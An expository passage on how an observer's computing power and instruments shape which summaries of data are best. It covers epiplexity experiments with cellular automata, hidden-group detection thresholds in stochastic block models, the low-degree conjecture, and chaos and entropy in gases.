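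Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Two flips cancel out, so after 48 steps on a row closed into a ring, each cell has the starting value of the cell 48 places to its left. A network only has to learn which cell to copy. The formulas for rules 30 and 54 are the same except that the cell and its left neighbour swap roles, yet the networks learned nothing about rule 30 and a great deal about rule 54.

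Finzi and colleagues attribute the result for rule 30 to limited computation, but the limit depends on the kind of learner as well as the number of operations. Running a rule for 48 steps on 100 million cells takes 4.8 billion cell updates, or about 50 billion operations if each update takes ten. The smallest network they trained has roughly 3,000 weights, so running it on the test set takes about 600 billion operations. A short program that ran rule 30 directly would fit within that budget and predict every cell. By the formal definition, the data therefore have almost no time-bounded entropy at these budgets. The measured values describe what transformers learn from examples, and Finzi and colleagues allow the definition to be restricted to models that a particular training method can reach. One likely obstacle is that the networks had at most nine layers of processing, and nobody knows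 a shortcut for computing 48 steps of rule 30.

Transformers can predict rule 30 over a few steps. In another experiment, they predicted the row eight steps later as well as any observer could. When they had to infer the earlier row from the later one, their predictions stayed worse than those of an observer with unlimited computing power. This fits the belief that rule 30 is hard to invert, though nobody has proved that it is.

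### Rule 30 with hidden cells

An observer may have to learn more than a process contains, even when the process is simple. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a reader has to infer the murderer from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested this kind of inference by running rule 30 for 4 steps on 32 cells and hiding the first h cells of the starting row, where h ranged from 0 to 5. The networks had to predict the final row from the visible cells.

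When h cells are hidden, each visible part has 2ʰ possible starting rows, so h bits of uncertainty about the final row remain. The networks reached this theoretical minimum for every h, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h. Their measured epiplexity also rose as more cells were hidden, although the program that generates the data only has to run the rule and delete some cells.

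Finzi and colleagues point out that these values match a strategy in which the network runs all 2ʰ candidates forwards (32 for five hidden cells) and rules some out as it receives each cell of the final row. They infer this strategy from the values and the final accuracy, and other strategies that produce the same values would fit equally well.

Inference can take less compute than this. In a related experiment, the networks predicted sequences of eight symbols in which each symbol's probability depended only on the symbol before it. Some probabilities were given and others were hidden. The networks learned to use the given ones and to estimate the rest from the sequence so far. Measured structure was higher when only some probabilities were hidden than when all or none were, because the networks needed both skills in that case.

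### The threshold at which simulation takes over

For rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the row 64 steps ahead. "Non-looped" networks predicted the final row directly. "Looped" networks predicted the row after every 4 steps, using their earlier predictions to make each new one, and reached the final row in 16 stages. The intermediate rows they predicted counted towards the running time and the length of the description.

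At small compute budgets, the non-looped networks gave the shorter total description. As the budget grew, their total description length fell and their epiplexity rose, so they were predicting better by learning more structure. Past a certain budget, the looped networks became the better model, and both the total description length and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly.

The figures below are invented, but they show how the total can keep falling while the model first grows and then shrinks.

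| Budget | Best model | Model | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | A few common patterns | 20 | 700 | 720 |
| Medium | Many patterns and how they interact | 60 | 500 | 560 |
| Large | The rule itself, run step by step | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Finzi and colleagues attribute the result to the patterns that rule 54 produces, some of which travel along the row and collide. A network without enough compute to follow every step can still predict fairly well by recognising these patterns and learning what happens when they meet. With more compute, it can learn more patterns and more kinds of collision, which makes the model longer. Once it has enough compute to run the rule, it no longer needs to learn the patterns and collisions, because the rule is short and its predictions are exact.

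The experiment measured description lengths and showed which kind of network was best at each budget. The claims that the non-looped networks had learned moving patterns and their collisions, and that the looped ones had learned the rule, are inferences from these results. Finzi and colleagues say only that the drop is "likely" due to the brute-force solution. Both the epiplexity and the total description length changed abruptly, which gives these inferences some support. If two smooth curves had simply crossed, the epiplexity would have jumped but the total would have changed smoothly. The abrupt drop in the total suggests that the looped networks suddenly became much more accurate, as one would expect if they had found an exact rule. However, the experiment covered a limited range of network sizes, which can make a change look sharper than it is.

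Finzi and colleagues also trained the looped networks on the correct intermediate rows, so the networks didn't have to learn that breaking the task into steps would be useful. The size of the steps also mattered. Networks that took 2, 4 or 8 stages had no advantage over predicting the final row directly, probably because each stage was still difficult and the intermediate rows required extra compute. An ordinary program could run rule 54 with far less compute than it takes to train these networks, so the threshold marks the point at which simulation becomes worthwhile for this kind of learner.

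Finzi and colleagues use the same idea to define emergence. They compare two observers, one with a much smaller time limit than the other. A system is "epiplexity-emergent" if both find about the same amount of structure in a single step, but the weaker observer finds more over many steps, by a margin that grows without limit as the system gets larger. They have not proved that any particular automaton meets this definition. The rule 54 experiment is evidence for the effect, but it can't show how the margin grows because it used only one size of system.

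If their reading is right, more computing power changed which summary was best, even though the data and the question stayed the same. Anyone who has computed the full row can still pick out the moving patterns. In terms of refinement and replacement, the concept of a moving pattern survives as a function of the cells, but the best model no longer uses it. The exact coarse-grainings of Israeli and Goldenfeld, by contrast, stay valid whatever the observer can compute.

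### Why natural data may behave differently

Finzi and colleagues regard rule 54 as unusual because its brute-force solution is feasible. With natural data and realistic budgets, they expect observers with more computation to find more structure. An observer might in principle replace everything it knows about text or images with a simulation of the basic laws of physics, but Finzi and colleagues doubt that any physical observer could run one.

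Their estimates for natural data fit this expectation. At a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, text had more epiplexity than chess games, and small images had the least. More than 99 percent of the information in the images looked random, mainly because the exact shade of each pixel is hard to predict. They also used published measurements of how a network's accuracy improves with its size and training data to derive a formula for the amount of structure learned. At small budgets, with typical values for text, ten times as much computation reveals about one and a half times as much structure. For a trillion tokens of text, the estimated structure levels off at about 90 billion bits, compared with about 2.7 trillion bits of apparent randomness.

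But the formula assumes that accuracy improves smoothly, which rules out a threshold like the one for rule 54. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their general argument may not account for sudden improvements. The formula's predictions therefore show what would happen without a threshold and are not evidence against one.

The amount of structure a network learns can also depend on the order of the data. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games with either the moves or the final board given first. Working out the board from the moves is straightforward, but the reverse is harder. With small compute budgets, the two orders gave about the same epiplexity. With larger budgets, putting the board first gave more, and networks trained this way were later better at judging which side had the advantage in a position.

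Finzi and colleagues also trained a network on the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos, to predict the state far enough ahead for small errors to grow by a factor of about 10¹³. Giving the network the starting state did not improve its predictions, but it still learned the butterfly-shaped distribution of states that the system visits. The result reflects the limits of measurement more than those of computing power, because the starting values were rounded to 10 bits each, or about one part in a thousand. Even an observer with unlimited computing power would have lost track of the exact state given the same readings.

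### Sophistication, logical depth and Crutchfield's hierarchy

Moshe Koppel proposed a similar measure, sophistication, in 1988. One version defines a string's sophistication as the length of the shortest description of a set in which the string is a typical member. A string of coin tosses is typical of the set of all strings of its length, which is easy to describe, so its sophistication is low. A string of zeros also has low sophistication, because the set containing only that string has a short description. A string has high sophistication only if it is not a typical member of any simple set.

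This definition puts no limit on computing time. If a short program could produce a complicated object after an enormous calculation, the object may count as unsophisticated even though no real observer could find or run the program. It is also hard to show that any particular string is sophisticated, because Chaitin's incompleteness theorem implies that a given system of mathematics can't prove a string's sophistication to be above some fixed limit, often no more than a few thousand bits.

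Simply adding a time limit to Koppel's definition of sophistication doesn't work. Koppel split a description into a program, which serves as the model, and the data it runs on, and required the program to halt on all data. This excludes a universal interpreter, which runs any program given to it, because some programs never halt. With a time limit, however, a short interpreter can stop any program that takes too long, so it always halts and can serve as the model for every string. Everything specific to the string then goes into the data, and every string has almost the same low sophistication. Epiplexity avoids this because its models must also calculate the probability of a given string within the time limit. An interpreter could do that only by finding the short programs that print the string, which is generally infeasible.

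Charles Bennett's logical depth, also from 1988, measures time instead of length. A string is deep if every program close to the shortest takes many steps to produce it. Strings of zeros and strings of coin tosses are both shallow, since a program close to the shortest can print either one quickly. Later work connected depth with sophistication. If neither rule 30 nor rule 54 has a shortcut, the shortest way to produce a later row from an earlier one is to run the rule, so the two rules' rows are about equally deep. Their epiplexity differs, because the transformers learned a lot of structure from rule 54 and essentially none from rule 30. Depth also doesn't depend on the observer's compute budget, whereas the epiplexity measured for rule 54 rose and then fell as the budget grew.

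The physicist James Crutchfield's account comes closest to the threshold result. In a 1994 paper, *The Calculi of Emergence*, he argued that what an observer takes to be ordered or random depends on its data, memory and time, and even more on the kind of model it uses. His observers start with a simple class of models. If their models keep growing as they account for more data, they move to a more powerful class in which a small model is enough. For example, an observer that can only memorise a fixed list of situations needs a longer list for every extra level of nested brackets, while one that can count needs only a single rule.

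The move from non-looped to looped networks resembles a step up Crutchfield's hierarchy, because a model that could repeat an operation removed the need for a growing catalogue of patterns. But Crutchfield's observers change class because their models grow too large, whereas in the rule 54 experiment the researchers supplied both kinds of network and a larger compute budget made the looped kind preferable. Crutchfield's emphasis on the kind of model also fits the results for rule 30, which transformers failed to predict even though an ordinary program could have done so with less computation.

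### Criticism and independent work

Other researchers have begun to examine epiplexity, mainly by testing whether data with more measured structure are more useful for training. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) uses a fixed training procedure and constructs a case in which one dataset scores higher on a practical measure of total structure, but another prepares a network better for a new task. It presents this case as a counterexample to the strong claim that more structure means better transfer. Its score is closer to an ordinary description-length measure than to formal epiplexity, and structure and usefulness could still be correlated in other settings. Finzi and colleagues had already warned that a network may learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a particular task.

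In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) studied a simplified stand-in for epiplexity that is quick enough to compute to use as a training goal. They proved that two representations of the same images can get identical scores even if one allows perfect classification and the other allows nothing better than guessing. They also trained networks on about 1.3 million photographs. An observer reduced its error by 84 percent when predicting one network's representations and by 19 percent when predicting another's, but the more predictable network classified 3.3 percent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 7.0 percent for the other. These results are weak evidence about epiplexity itself because they concern the stand-in and the networks had trained only briefly.

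Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, use epiplexity to compare how efficiently machines turn energy into knowledge. They treat it as a working measure that depends on a stated coding method and budget, and they do not assume that it equals the mutual information between a learner and its environment. A high epiplexity shows that a learner needed a long model under those conditions, which may be because the world is complicated or because the learner lacked the computing power to use a simpler description. The rule 54 experiment is the clearest example of the second possibility, though it appears to rest so far on work by the group that proposed the measure.

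## Hidden groups in random networks: patterns present but hard to find

The threshold for rule 54 depended on the kind of learner. In random networks with hidden groups, many different methods fail at the same threshold, although nobody designed these networks to hide anything.

The stochastic block model is a recipe for such networks. Divide n people at random into q groups of about equal size, then link each pair with probability c_in/n if they belong to the same group and c_out/n if they don't. The average number of links per person, called the mean degree, is

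c = (c_in + (q − 1)c_out) / q

The observer sees every link and knows the recipe and its numbers, but not who belongs to which group.

Group membership is the natural summary of such a network. With a million people, two groups, c_in = 8 and c_out = 2, the network has about 2.5 million links, while recording group membership takes one bit per person. Once an observer knows the groups, the links in one part of the network don't help predict links elsewhere, just as the first batch of die rolls didn't help predict later rolls once the bias was known.

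Nobody could place everyone in the right group, because about one person in 150 has no links. Detecting the groups therefore means reliably placing more people correctly than the fraction 1/q that random guessing achieves. The names of the groups don't matter.

### The Kesten–Stigum condition

Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks*, used methods from the physics of disordered materials to work out when detection is possible. Their algorithm, belief propagation, estimates the probability that each person belongs to each group, and repeatedly updates these estimates using those for the people linked to that person. If everyone starts with a probability of 1/q for each of the q groups, updating changes nothing. The algorithm therefore starts with estimates that lean slightly, at random, towards one group or another,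 and the outcome depends on whether these leanings grow or die away.

A leaning is multiplied by λ = (c_in − c_out)/(qc) at each link it crosses, because a neighbour's group is only partial evidence about one's own. But there are about cᵏ people k links away, and their independent leanings add up to about √(cᵏ) times a single one. After k updates, the typical leaning has therefore changed by a factor of (|λ|√c)ᵏ. It grows if |λ|√c is greater than 1, which is the same as

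|c_in − c_out| > q√c

This is the Kesten–Stigum condition, named after two mathematicians who found the same threshold in 1966 while studying populations with several types of individual.

With two groups and a mean degree of 5, the difference has to exceed 2√5, or about 4.47.

| c_in and c_out | Links per person inside and outside the group | Difference | Leaning after one update | Leaning after ten updates |
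|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 4 and 1 | 6 | × 1.34 | × 19 |
| 6 and 4 | 3 and 2 | 2 | × 0.45 | × 0.0003 |

In the 8-and-2 network, belief propagation detects the groups in time roughly proportional to the size of the network. In the 6-and-4 network, it ends with every forecast at 50 percent, although 60 percent of the links run inside groups. More computing power would not help there. *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (Mossel, Sly and Sohn, 2022) cites an earlier proof that with two groups, no method can beat guessing below the threshold. A formula from Decelle and colleagues suggests that this is because about 2^(0.93n) ways of halving the 6-and-4 network have as many links inside the halves as the true division, and a typical one resembles the true division no more than a random guess would.

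The condition also corrected an assumption about a popular test for group-finding software, in which the network has four groups and an average of 16 links per person. Researchers had assumed that the groups were detectable whenever people averaged more than 4 links within their own group, and that any failure was due to the software. Decelle and colleagues put the limit at 7 for large networks.

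### Impossible, hard and easy

With two groups, the limit for efficient observers is the same as the limit for observers with unlimited computing power, but the limits can differ when there are more groups. Decelle and colleagues' clearest example has five groups and no links inside any of them, so c_in = 0 and c_out = 1.25c. The Kesten–Stigum condition becomes 1.25c > 5√c, or c > 16.

To test whether the groups leave a trace below that point, they ran belief propagation on networks of 100,000 nodes, starting from either random forecasts or the true groups.

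| Mean degree | Random start | Start from the true groups | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12.84 | Learns nothing | Loses the groups | Impossible for anyone |
| 12.84 to 13.23 | Learns nothing | Stays near the groups | Impossible for anyone |
| 13.23 to 16 | Learns nothing | Stays near the groups | Possible only by infeasible search |
| Above 16 | Finds the groups | Stays near the groups | Easy |

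Between 12.84 and 13.23, a huge number of unrelated divisions fit the network as well as the true one, so even an observer with unlimited computing power couldn't tell which is right. Above 13.23, the true division and its close variants outweigh all the others. An observer who examined every division would find them, but a network of only 1,000 people has about 10⁶⁹⁹ divisions.

Decelle and colleagues had already described the hard and easy regions in a shorter paper, *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks* (2011). Their analysis was not a proof, but others have since proved parts of it. Efficient methods succeed above the Kesten–Stigum threshold for every fixed number of groups. Whether an observer with unlimited computing power can succeed below it depends on the number of groups and on how links are distributed within and between them, as Mossel and colleagues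 explain.

| Number of groups | Links mostly inside groups | Links mostly between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No middle region | No middle region |
| 3 | None at large mean degree, otherwise open | None at large mean degree, otherwise open |
| 4 | None at large mean degree, otherwise open | None at large mean degree, but one exists at some small ones |
| 5 to 10 | Proved only for a related problem on trees | Exists |
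| 11 or more | Exists | Exists |

In the tree problem, a root passes a label to its descendants with occasional errors, and an observer tries to recover the root's label from the most distant generation. The surroundings of a typical person in a sparse network look like such a tree, so Mossel and colleagues treat the tree result as evidence about networks. *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* (Ghandali, 2026) describes the middle region as established for all q ≥ 5, which goes further than Mossel and colleagues' results for networks with 5 to 10 groups and links mostly within groups.

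### Evidence that the search is infeasible

These proofs show that an observer with unlimited computing power can detect the groups at some settings below the threshold, but nobody has proved that an efficient observer can't detect them there.

One reason to believe it is that the known methods fail at the same place. Ghandali simulated networks of up to 300,000 nodes and found that, in the middle region for five groups, every method that started without information did no better than chance. An observer in this position also can't learn how strong the grouping is, because estimating λ from its uniform forecasts just returns whatever value it first assumed.

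Researchers have also proved limits on a broad class of methods, the low-degree polynomials. Let A₁₂ be 1 if persons 1 and 2 are linked and 0 otherwise. The product A₁₂A₂₃A₁₃ is 1 only if persons 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, so summing these products over all trios counts the triangles. This sum is a polynomial of degree 3 because each product has three factors. The linear observer of the three coins was limited to degree 1, but computing the parity required degree 3. Polynomials whose degree grows like log n can imitate belief propagation and many other standard methods.

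The low-degree advantage measures how well a polynomial f separates networks with hidden groups from purely random ones:

advantage = | average of f with groups − average of f without | / standard deviation of f without

In the five-group example with c = 14, a purely random network has on average c³/6, or about 457, triangles, however many people it contains. The network with groups has about 429, because a triangle needs people from three different groups. The count in a random network typically varies by about 21, so the triangle count's advantage is about 1.3. An observer who guessed from this count alone would be right about 75% of the time.

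Efficient tests therefore do better in the middle region than on the output of a pseudorandom generator, where their advantage over guessing is negligible. But the triangle count doesn't show who belongs to which group, and it doesn't become more reliable as the network grows. Ghandali shows that below the threshold, counting longer loops as well can't bring the success rate close to 100 percent.

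Polynomials are even worse at finding the groups themselves. *Sharp Phase Transitions in Estimation with Low-Degree Polynomials* (2025) proves that below the threshold, polynomials do no better than chance even if their degree grows as a small power of n. *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound* (2025) extends this to any number of groups well below √n. With more than √n groups (1,000 for a million people), an efficient method that counts long paths succeeds below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, which had looked like a general limit. *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities* (Carpentier and Giraud, 2025) proves that low-degree polynomials fail below a new, lower threshold in this case.

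A reduction would be stronger evidence, like the proof that predicting the squaring generator's bits would solve a problem already believed to be hard. Reductions between random problems are hard to construct because they must turn typical cases of one problem into typical cases of the other. For the block model, *Low degree conjecture implies sharp computational thresholds in stochastic block model* (2025) derives the hardness of finding the groups from a form of the low-degree conjecture, so its proof depends on that conjecture being true.

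### The low-degree conjecture

Loosely stated, the low-degree conjecture is that for a certain class of problems, if low-degree polynomials fail, so does every polynomial-time method. This can't be true of all problems. Suppose an observer receives a long list of equations, each giving the parity of a few unknown bits, and has to decide whether any choice of bits satisfies them all. Low-degree polynomials do no better than guessing, but Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, solves the problem quickly. It stops working if even a small fraction of the equations contain errors.

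Samuel Hopkins's 2018 version therefore added conditions. The network with hidden structure must be statistically unchanged when its nodes are renumbered, and the comparison network must have independent links. If polynomials of degree slightly above log n have only a bounded advantage, the conjecture predicts that no polynomial-time test can distinguish the two networks with almost no error once a fixed fraction of the possible links has been replaced by coin tosses.

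Researchers have since found counterexamples to both the general idea and this precise version. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refuted a broader version, which predicts longer running times when polynomials of higher degree fail. Its counterexample met Hopkins's conditions, and the test ran far faster than predicted but still slower than polynomial time. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) then refuted the precise version with a test that runs in polynomial time.

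Mao gives each node a hidden string of bits and uses a randomly chosen algebraic formula to calculate from two nodes' strings whether they are linked. Any small set of links looks exactly like coin tosses, so low-degree polynomials do no better than guessing at telling this network from a random one. Mao's test can tell them apart. For each of about √n nodes, it records which of a few anchor nodes that node is linked to. It then expands each record by multiplying its entries in many combinations, and uses Gaussian elimination to check whether the expanded records are linearly dependent. They almost never are in a random network, but they are in Mao's, even after a small amount of noise is added. The work is a single-author preprint. Mao developed the proofs with the help of ChatGPT and reports checking each one independently.

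An observer limited to low-degree polynomials would therefore summarise Mao's network differently from one that can use Gaussian elimination, although both are efficient. As with rule 30, the summary depends on the kind of computation the observer can do as well as the amount.

Other exceptions are less artificial than Mao's highly engineered example. In *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026) study a problem they call natural and basic, related to finding a flat surface that contains many of the points in a noisy cloud. A simple polynomial-time method solves it in cases the low-degree approach predicts to be hard. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives an efficient method for certain noisy parity equations that the low-degree approach also predicts to be hard, though these equations lack the symmetry Hopkins required.

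There is little proof that other methods must fail when low-degree polynomials do. Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, show that for a list of bits whose order carries no information, if low-degree polynomials fail, no method can succeed once noise is added. For tables of numbers, which are closer to networks, they rule out only tests based on counting one small pattern, and not yet standard methods that use a table's eigenvalues.

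None of these counterexamples gives an efficient way to find groups in the middle region. Buhai and colleagues think that low-degree failure may still count as evidence of hardness. *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) still relies on it for natural problems but notes that nobody fully understands which problems qualify. The evidence of hardness is stronger for the block model than for most problems, because researchers have tried many methods on it over fifteen years and it has no obvious algebraic structure of the kind Mao exploited. But this evidence is weaker than it looked before 2025, when no counterexample to Hopkins's conditions was known.

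### A pattern that nobody hid

If the middle region is as hard as it appears, an efficient observer of the five-group network at c = 14 can do little better than describe it as a random network with a mean degree of 14, perhaps with slightly too few triangles. An unbounded observer would summarise the same network by its groups. The groups would be hard to find even though the only rule is that people in the same group don't link, whereas cryptographers choose their rules because they are hard to reverse.

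This fits the view that the system determines which summaries are possible and computing power determines which of them an observer can use. The groups caused the links, so it would be odd to say they don't exist for an observer who can't find them. But causing the links isn't enough to make the groups a usable summary. In the 6-and-4 network, the groups also shaped every link, but no observer can recover them from the links.

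The example gives less support to the idea that each increase in computing power brings a different summary. Decelle and colleagues expect almost no middle ground between problems that take linear time and problems that take exponential time. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) cites low-degree evidence that detection below the threshold takes time exponential in some power of n. For large networks, observers with very different but feasible amounts of computing power, such as a laptop and a data centre, would therefore both find the groups at c = 17 and both miss them at c = 15.

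### How wide the middle region is

The middle region is also small in networks where most links run inside groups, which is the kind people usually have in mind. Decelle and colleagues found it extremely narrow for five or more groups and absent for four or fewer. With ten groups and a mean degree of 10, the Kesten–Stigum condition requires c_in to be about 5.6 times c_out. The share of people placed correctly drops abruptly near that ratio, but Decelle and colleagues could not clearly separate the thresholds even in simulations with 500,000 nodes.

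The region is much wider when links run only between groups. For a large number of groups q, it extends from a mean degree of about 2q ln q to (q − 1)², or roughly 920 to 9,800 for 100 groups. Some real networks have links mainly between groups. Predators in a food web may form a group because they eat similar prey rather than each other, and in English text nouns often follow adjectives but seldom other nouns. However, these examples don't have 100 equal groups with no internal links.

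The analysis also assumes that every group has the same mean degree. If one group's members have more links on average than another's, an observer can do better than chance by sorting people by their number of links, so no setting is impossible. There can still be a hard region, where efficient methods do better than chance but much worse than an exhaustive search.

Decelle and colleagues thought the middle region was unlikely to matter for real networks, though they had not done a survey to check. They tested their algorithm on two small networks with obvious groups. One was a karate club whose 34 members had 78 friendships and later split into two factions. In one of the algorithm's fits, the club has two nearly equal groups, with c_in at about 8.4 and c_out at 1.3. The difference of 7.1 is well above the bound of 4.3 for two equal groups with the club's mean degree, so the club is in the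 easy region.

The algorithm also found a second stable fit, which puts about 15 percent of the members in one group and 85 percent in the other. The fit it reached depended on its starting parameters. A slower, essentially exact method found the same two fits, so for this club, more computing power does not determine which summary is better. Real networks also don't generally have a definite number of groups in this model, since adding more groups usually keeps improving the fit.

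## A gas in a box: limits of measurement and limits of computation

An observer of a random network sees every link, so only the difficulty of the computation can keep it from finding the hidden groups. With a gas, no observer can see every molecule, so finding out whether computing power shapes the summary requires separating its effect from the limits of the instruments.

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, yet at equilibrium an engineer can describe it by its pressure, volume and temperature. This description works because collisions leave the total energy unchanged, as on Wentworth's billiard table, and the number of molecules and the volume of the box also stay the same. In an ideal gas, the energy, number of molecules and volume determine the pressure and temperature. About 3 × 10¹⁸ molecules hit each square millimetre of wall every millisecond, so the pressure varies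 by chance over that time by only around one part in a billion.

### How fast an error grows

Suppose a molecule sets off in a direction that differs from the predicted one by a small angle Δθ, in radians. By the time it reaches the next molecule, a distance L away, it is off course by L × Δθ, so it strikes a slightly different point. If the molecules are hard spheres of diameter d, the line between their centres at impact turns by about L × Δθ / d. The struck molecule moves off roughly along that line, so

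new error ≈ (L/d) × old error

In ordinary air, L is about 68 nanometres and d is about 0.37 nanometres, so each collision multiplies the error by roughly 200. The table starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁵ radians.

| Collisions | Error in direction (radians) | Miss distance at the next molecule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ nm |
| 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ nm |
| 4 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001 nm |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.02 nm |
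| 6 | 0.06 | 4 nm |

After six collisions, which take about a nanosecond, the forecast is wrong by more than ten molecular diameters, and the next collision will involve a different molecule from the one forecast. Each further collision requires about 2.3 more decimal digits of starting accuracy. A forecast for one microsecond, or about 7,000 collisions, would need some 16,000 digits.

Errors grow more slowly when the obstacles are large compared with the gaps between them. Heninger (2023) calculates that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an error the size of an atom reaches the size of the disks after 12 bounces. A gas is sensitive to almost any disturbance. A course note by Hammett cites a textbook exercise in which the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the universe completely changes the paths of air molecules after about 60 collisions.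 Hammett adds that chaos changes the timing of events more than the range of possible events, so it can move rain from 30 July to 28 July but can't make it snow in New York in July.

Quantum mechanics rules out the accuracy assumed in the table. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, treat molecules as billiard balls. The more precisely one fixes a ball's sideways position, the less precisely one can fix its sideways speed, so the uncertainty in its point of impact has a minimum. For nitrogen in air, they put this minimum at 2.9 nanometres, about 18 times the molecule's radius. They assume a distance between collisions about five times the usual figure of 68 nanometres. With the usual figure, their formula gives 1.3 nanometres, still eight times the radius. Prediction therefore fails before the first collision. By the same formula,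 prediction is possible for about 8 collisions in a game of billiards and 25 on a bumper car ride.

### Removing one limit at a time

Even with a perfect computer, an observer using real instruments can't follow the molecules for a nanosecond, because its measurements aren't precise enough. If the data were perfect, a real computer would still be too slow, at least for a classical gas. The molecules in a litre of air collide about 10³² times a second, so a machine that handled 10¹⁸ collisions per second would take three million years to simulate one second.

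Limits on measurement and computation both restrict how well an observer can predict a gas, but even unlimited computing power would not help without better measurements. The essay *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* therefore concludes that even a superintelligence would predict a gas as a human scientist does, by tracking conserved quantities such as energy and treating everything else as random.

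That conclusion depends on how far ahead the observer is looking, because sound waves and draughts also carry information for a while. *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?* describes a forecaster with unlimited computing power who knows the position and velocity of every atom in a cubic metre of argon, except that one atom may be out of place by an ångström (a tenth of a nanometre). The forecaster must say which half of the box will hold more atoms after 20 seconds. The person who posed the question thinks this is impossible, because each atom will have collided millions of times. Another forum member expects the forecaster to be right more than 99.999 percent of the time, because some structure should survive among so many molecules. Much depends on how quickly the largest sound waves fade, which is determined by the gas's viscosity and not by the forecaster's computing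 power. A wave as long as the box shifts atoms from one half to the other and takes only a few numbers to describe, so if such waves last long enough, the best summary includes them as well as pressure, volume and temperature.

### Pressure and a single molecule

In a conversation published in 2024, Martín Soto asked John Wentworth whether natural abstractions depend on an observer's goals. Someone who cares only about the position of one molecule seems to have no use for pressure, because pressure gives no information about where that molecule is.

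Wentworth replied that pressure, volume and temperature would still be the right summary for predicting that molecule's position much later. Because the gas is chaotic, no realistic observation made now could improve on a forecast based on them. If someone wanted the tenth binary digit of the position, no observation would help, so the best summary would be empty.

Soto objected that microstates can be grouped in many ways, and that pressure is a good summary only for some of these groupings. Wentworth answered that observers can't choose freely among them, because their instruments determine which microstates they can tell apart. Observers can choose only how much more detail to discard. For a gas, the limited precision of the instruments already picks out the usual variables.

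Soto concluded, and Wentworth agreed, that natural abstractions depend on the observer, because an observer with different sensors would start from different distinctions and might end up with a different summary. Computing power matters only later, as one reason for discarding information the sensors have supplied.

This leaves room for observers to disagree, but Wentworth expects the disagreement to shrink. An agent that doesn't know what it will need has reason to learn many abstractions and pick up others as needed. Soto added that such agents can extend their senses, as people did when they built thermal cameras. Soto had raised the issue because Wentworth hopes to use shared abstractions to understand the inside of an AI, and an AI that cared about patterns of molecules might have formed different ones. Wentworth thinks people could learn those concepts too once they paid attention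 to them. Neither gave a numerical estimate of how closely different observers would agree, though Soto said he would like one.

The argument is strong for gases because chaos destroys the discarded details. It doesn't apply to an encrypted message, where an observer can have all the data needed for a perfect forecast but be unable to compute it.

### Entropy and the variables one controls

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that a system's entropy depends on which variables an experimenter can measure and control. He imagined two kinds of argon that no present instrument can distinguish. When they mix, today's physicists record no change in entropy. If someone later found a substance that absorbed only one kind, engineers could use it to obtain work from the mixing, up to about 1,700 joules for half a mole of each kind at room temperature. Physicists would then say that the mixing increased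 the entropy, but their predecessors would still have made no mistake about any experiment they could perform.

Shalizi and Moore object to the view that entropy is purely a measure of ignorance. If it were, they say, an ice cube would melt because an observer had become ignorant enough about it. The objection is weaker against Jaynes's argon example, because nobody's ignorance causes anything there. For a given set of substances and instruments, the amount of work they can extract is a physical fact.

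"What Is a Macrostate? Subjective Observations and Objective Dynamics" argues that macrostates are both subjective and objective, because people choose what to observe and the dynamics determine the rest. It compares levels of description by calculating how much of the information in each description bears on that description's own future. For the energy of a cubic centimetre of argon, the share is 87 percent over a millisecond. For the full microstate, it is only 50 percent over a nanosecond, which is a million times shorter.

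The right variables also depend on the time between observations. Over a year, the molecules in a litre of gas at fixed temperature mix so thoroughly that earlier readings of its pressure and energy have no predictive value. Glass is brittle when stressed suddenly but flows like a liquid when stressed very slowly. None of these differences comes from the observer's computing power.

Shalizi and Moore don't explain why one may treat a deterministic gas as random. They suspect the answer is how thoroughly the dynamics mix the few quantities people observe, together with the assumption that the world began in a typical state.

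### The spin echo

Once a gas looks disordered, an experimenter generally cannot return it to its earlier state. Some systems can be returned, as Erwin Hahn showed in 1950 when he discovered the spin echo.

The nuclei of hydrogen atoms behave like tiny magnets. In a magnetic field, a radio pulse can make them all point the same way, at right angles to the field. They then rotate together and produce a signal. But the field is never perfectly even, so some nuclei rotate slightly faster than others. Their directions spread out until their magnetism cancels and the signal disappears. To anyone who measures only their total magnetism, the nuclei now look completely disordered.

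A second pulse reverses each spin's lead or lag. A spin that was 30 degrees ahead is now 30 degrees behind, but it still rotates faster than average, so it catches up in the same time it took to get ahead. The table gives the angles of three spins relative to one that rotates at the average rate.

| Time | Slow spin | Average spin | Fast spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 20 ms, before the second pulse | −200° | 0° | +500° |
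| 20 ms, after the second pulse | +200° | 0° | −500° |
| 40 ms | 0° | 0° | 0° |

At 40 milliseconds the spins line up and the signal returns. While the signal was gone, the order remained in the correlation between each spin's direction and the strength of the field around it.

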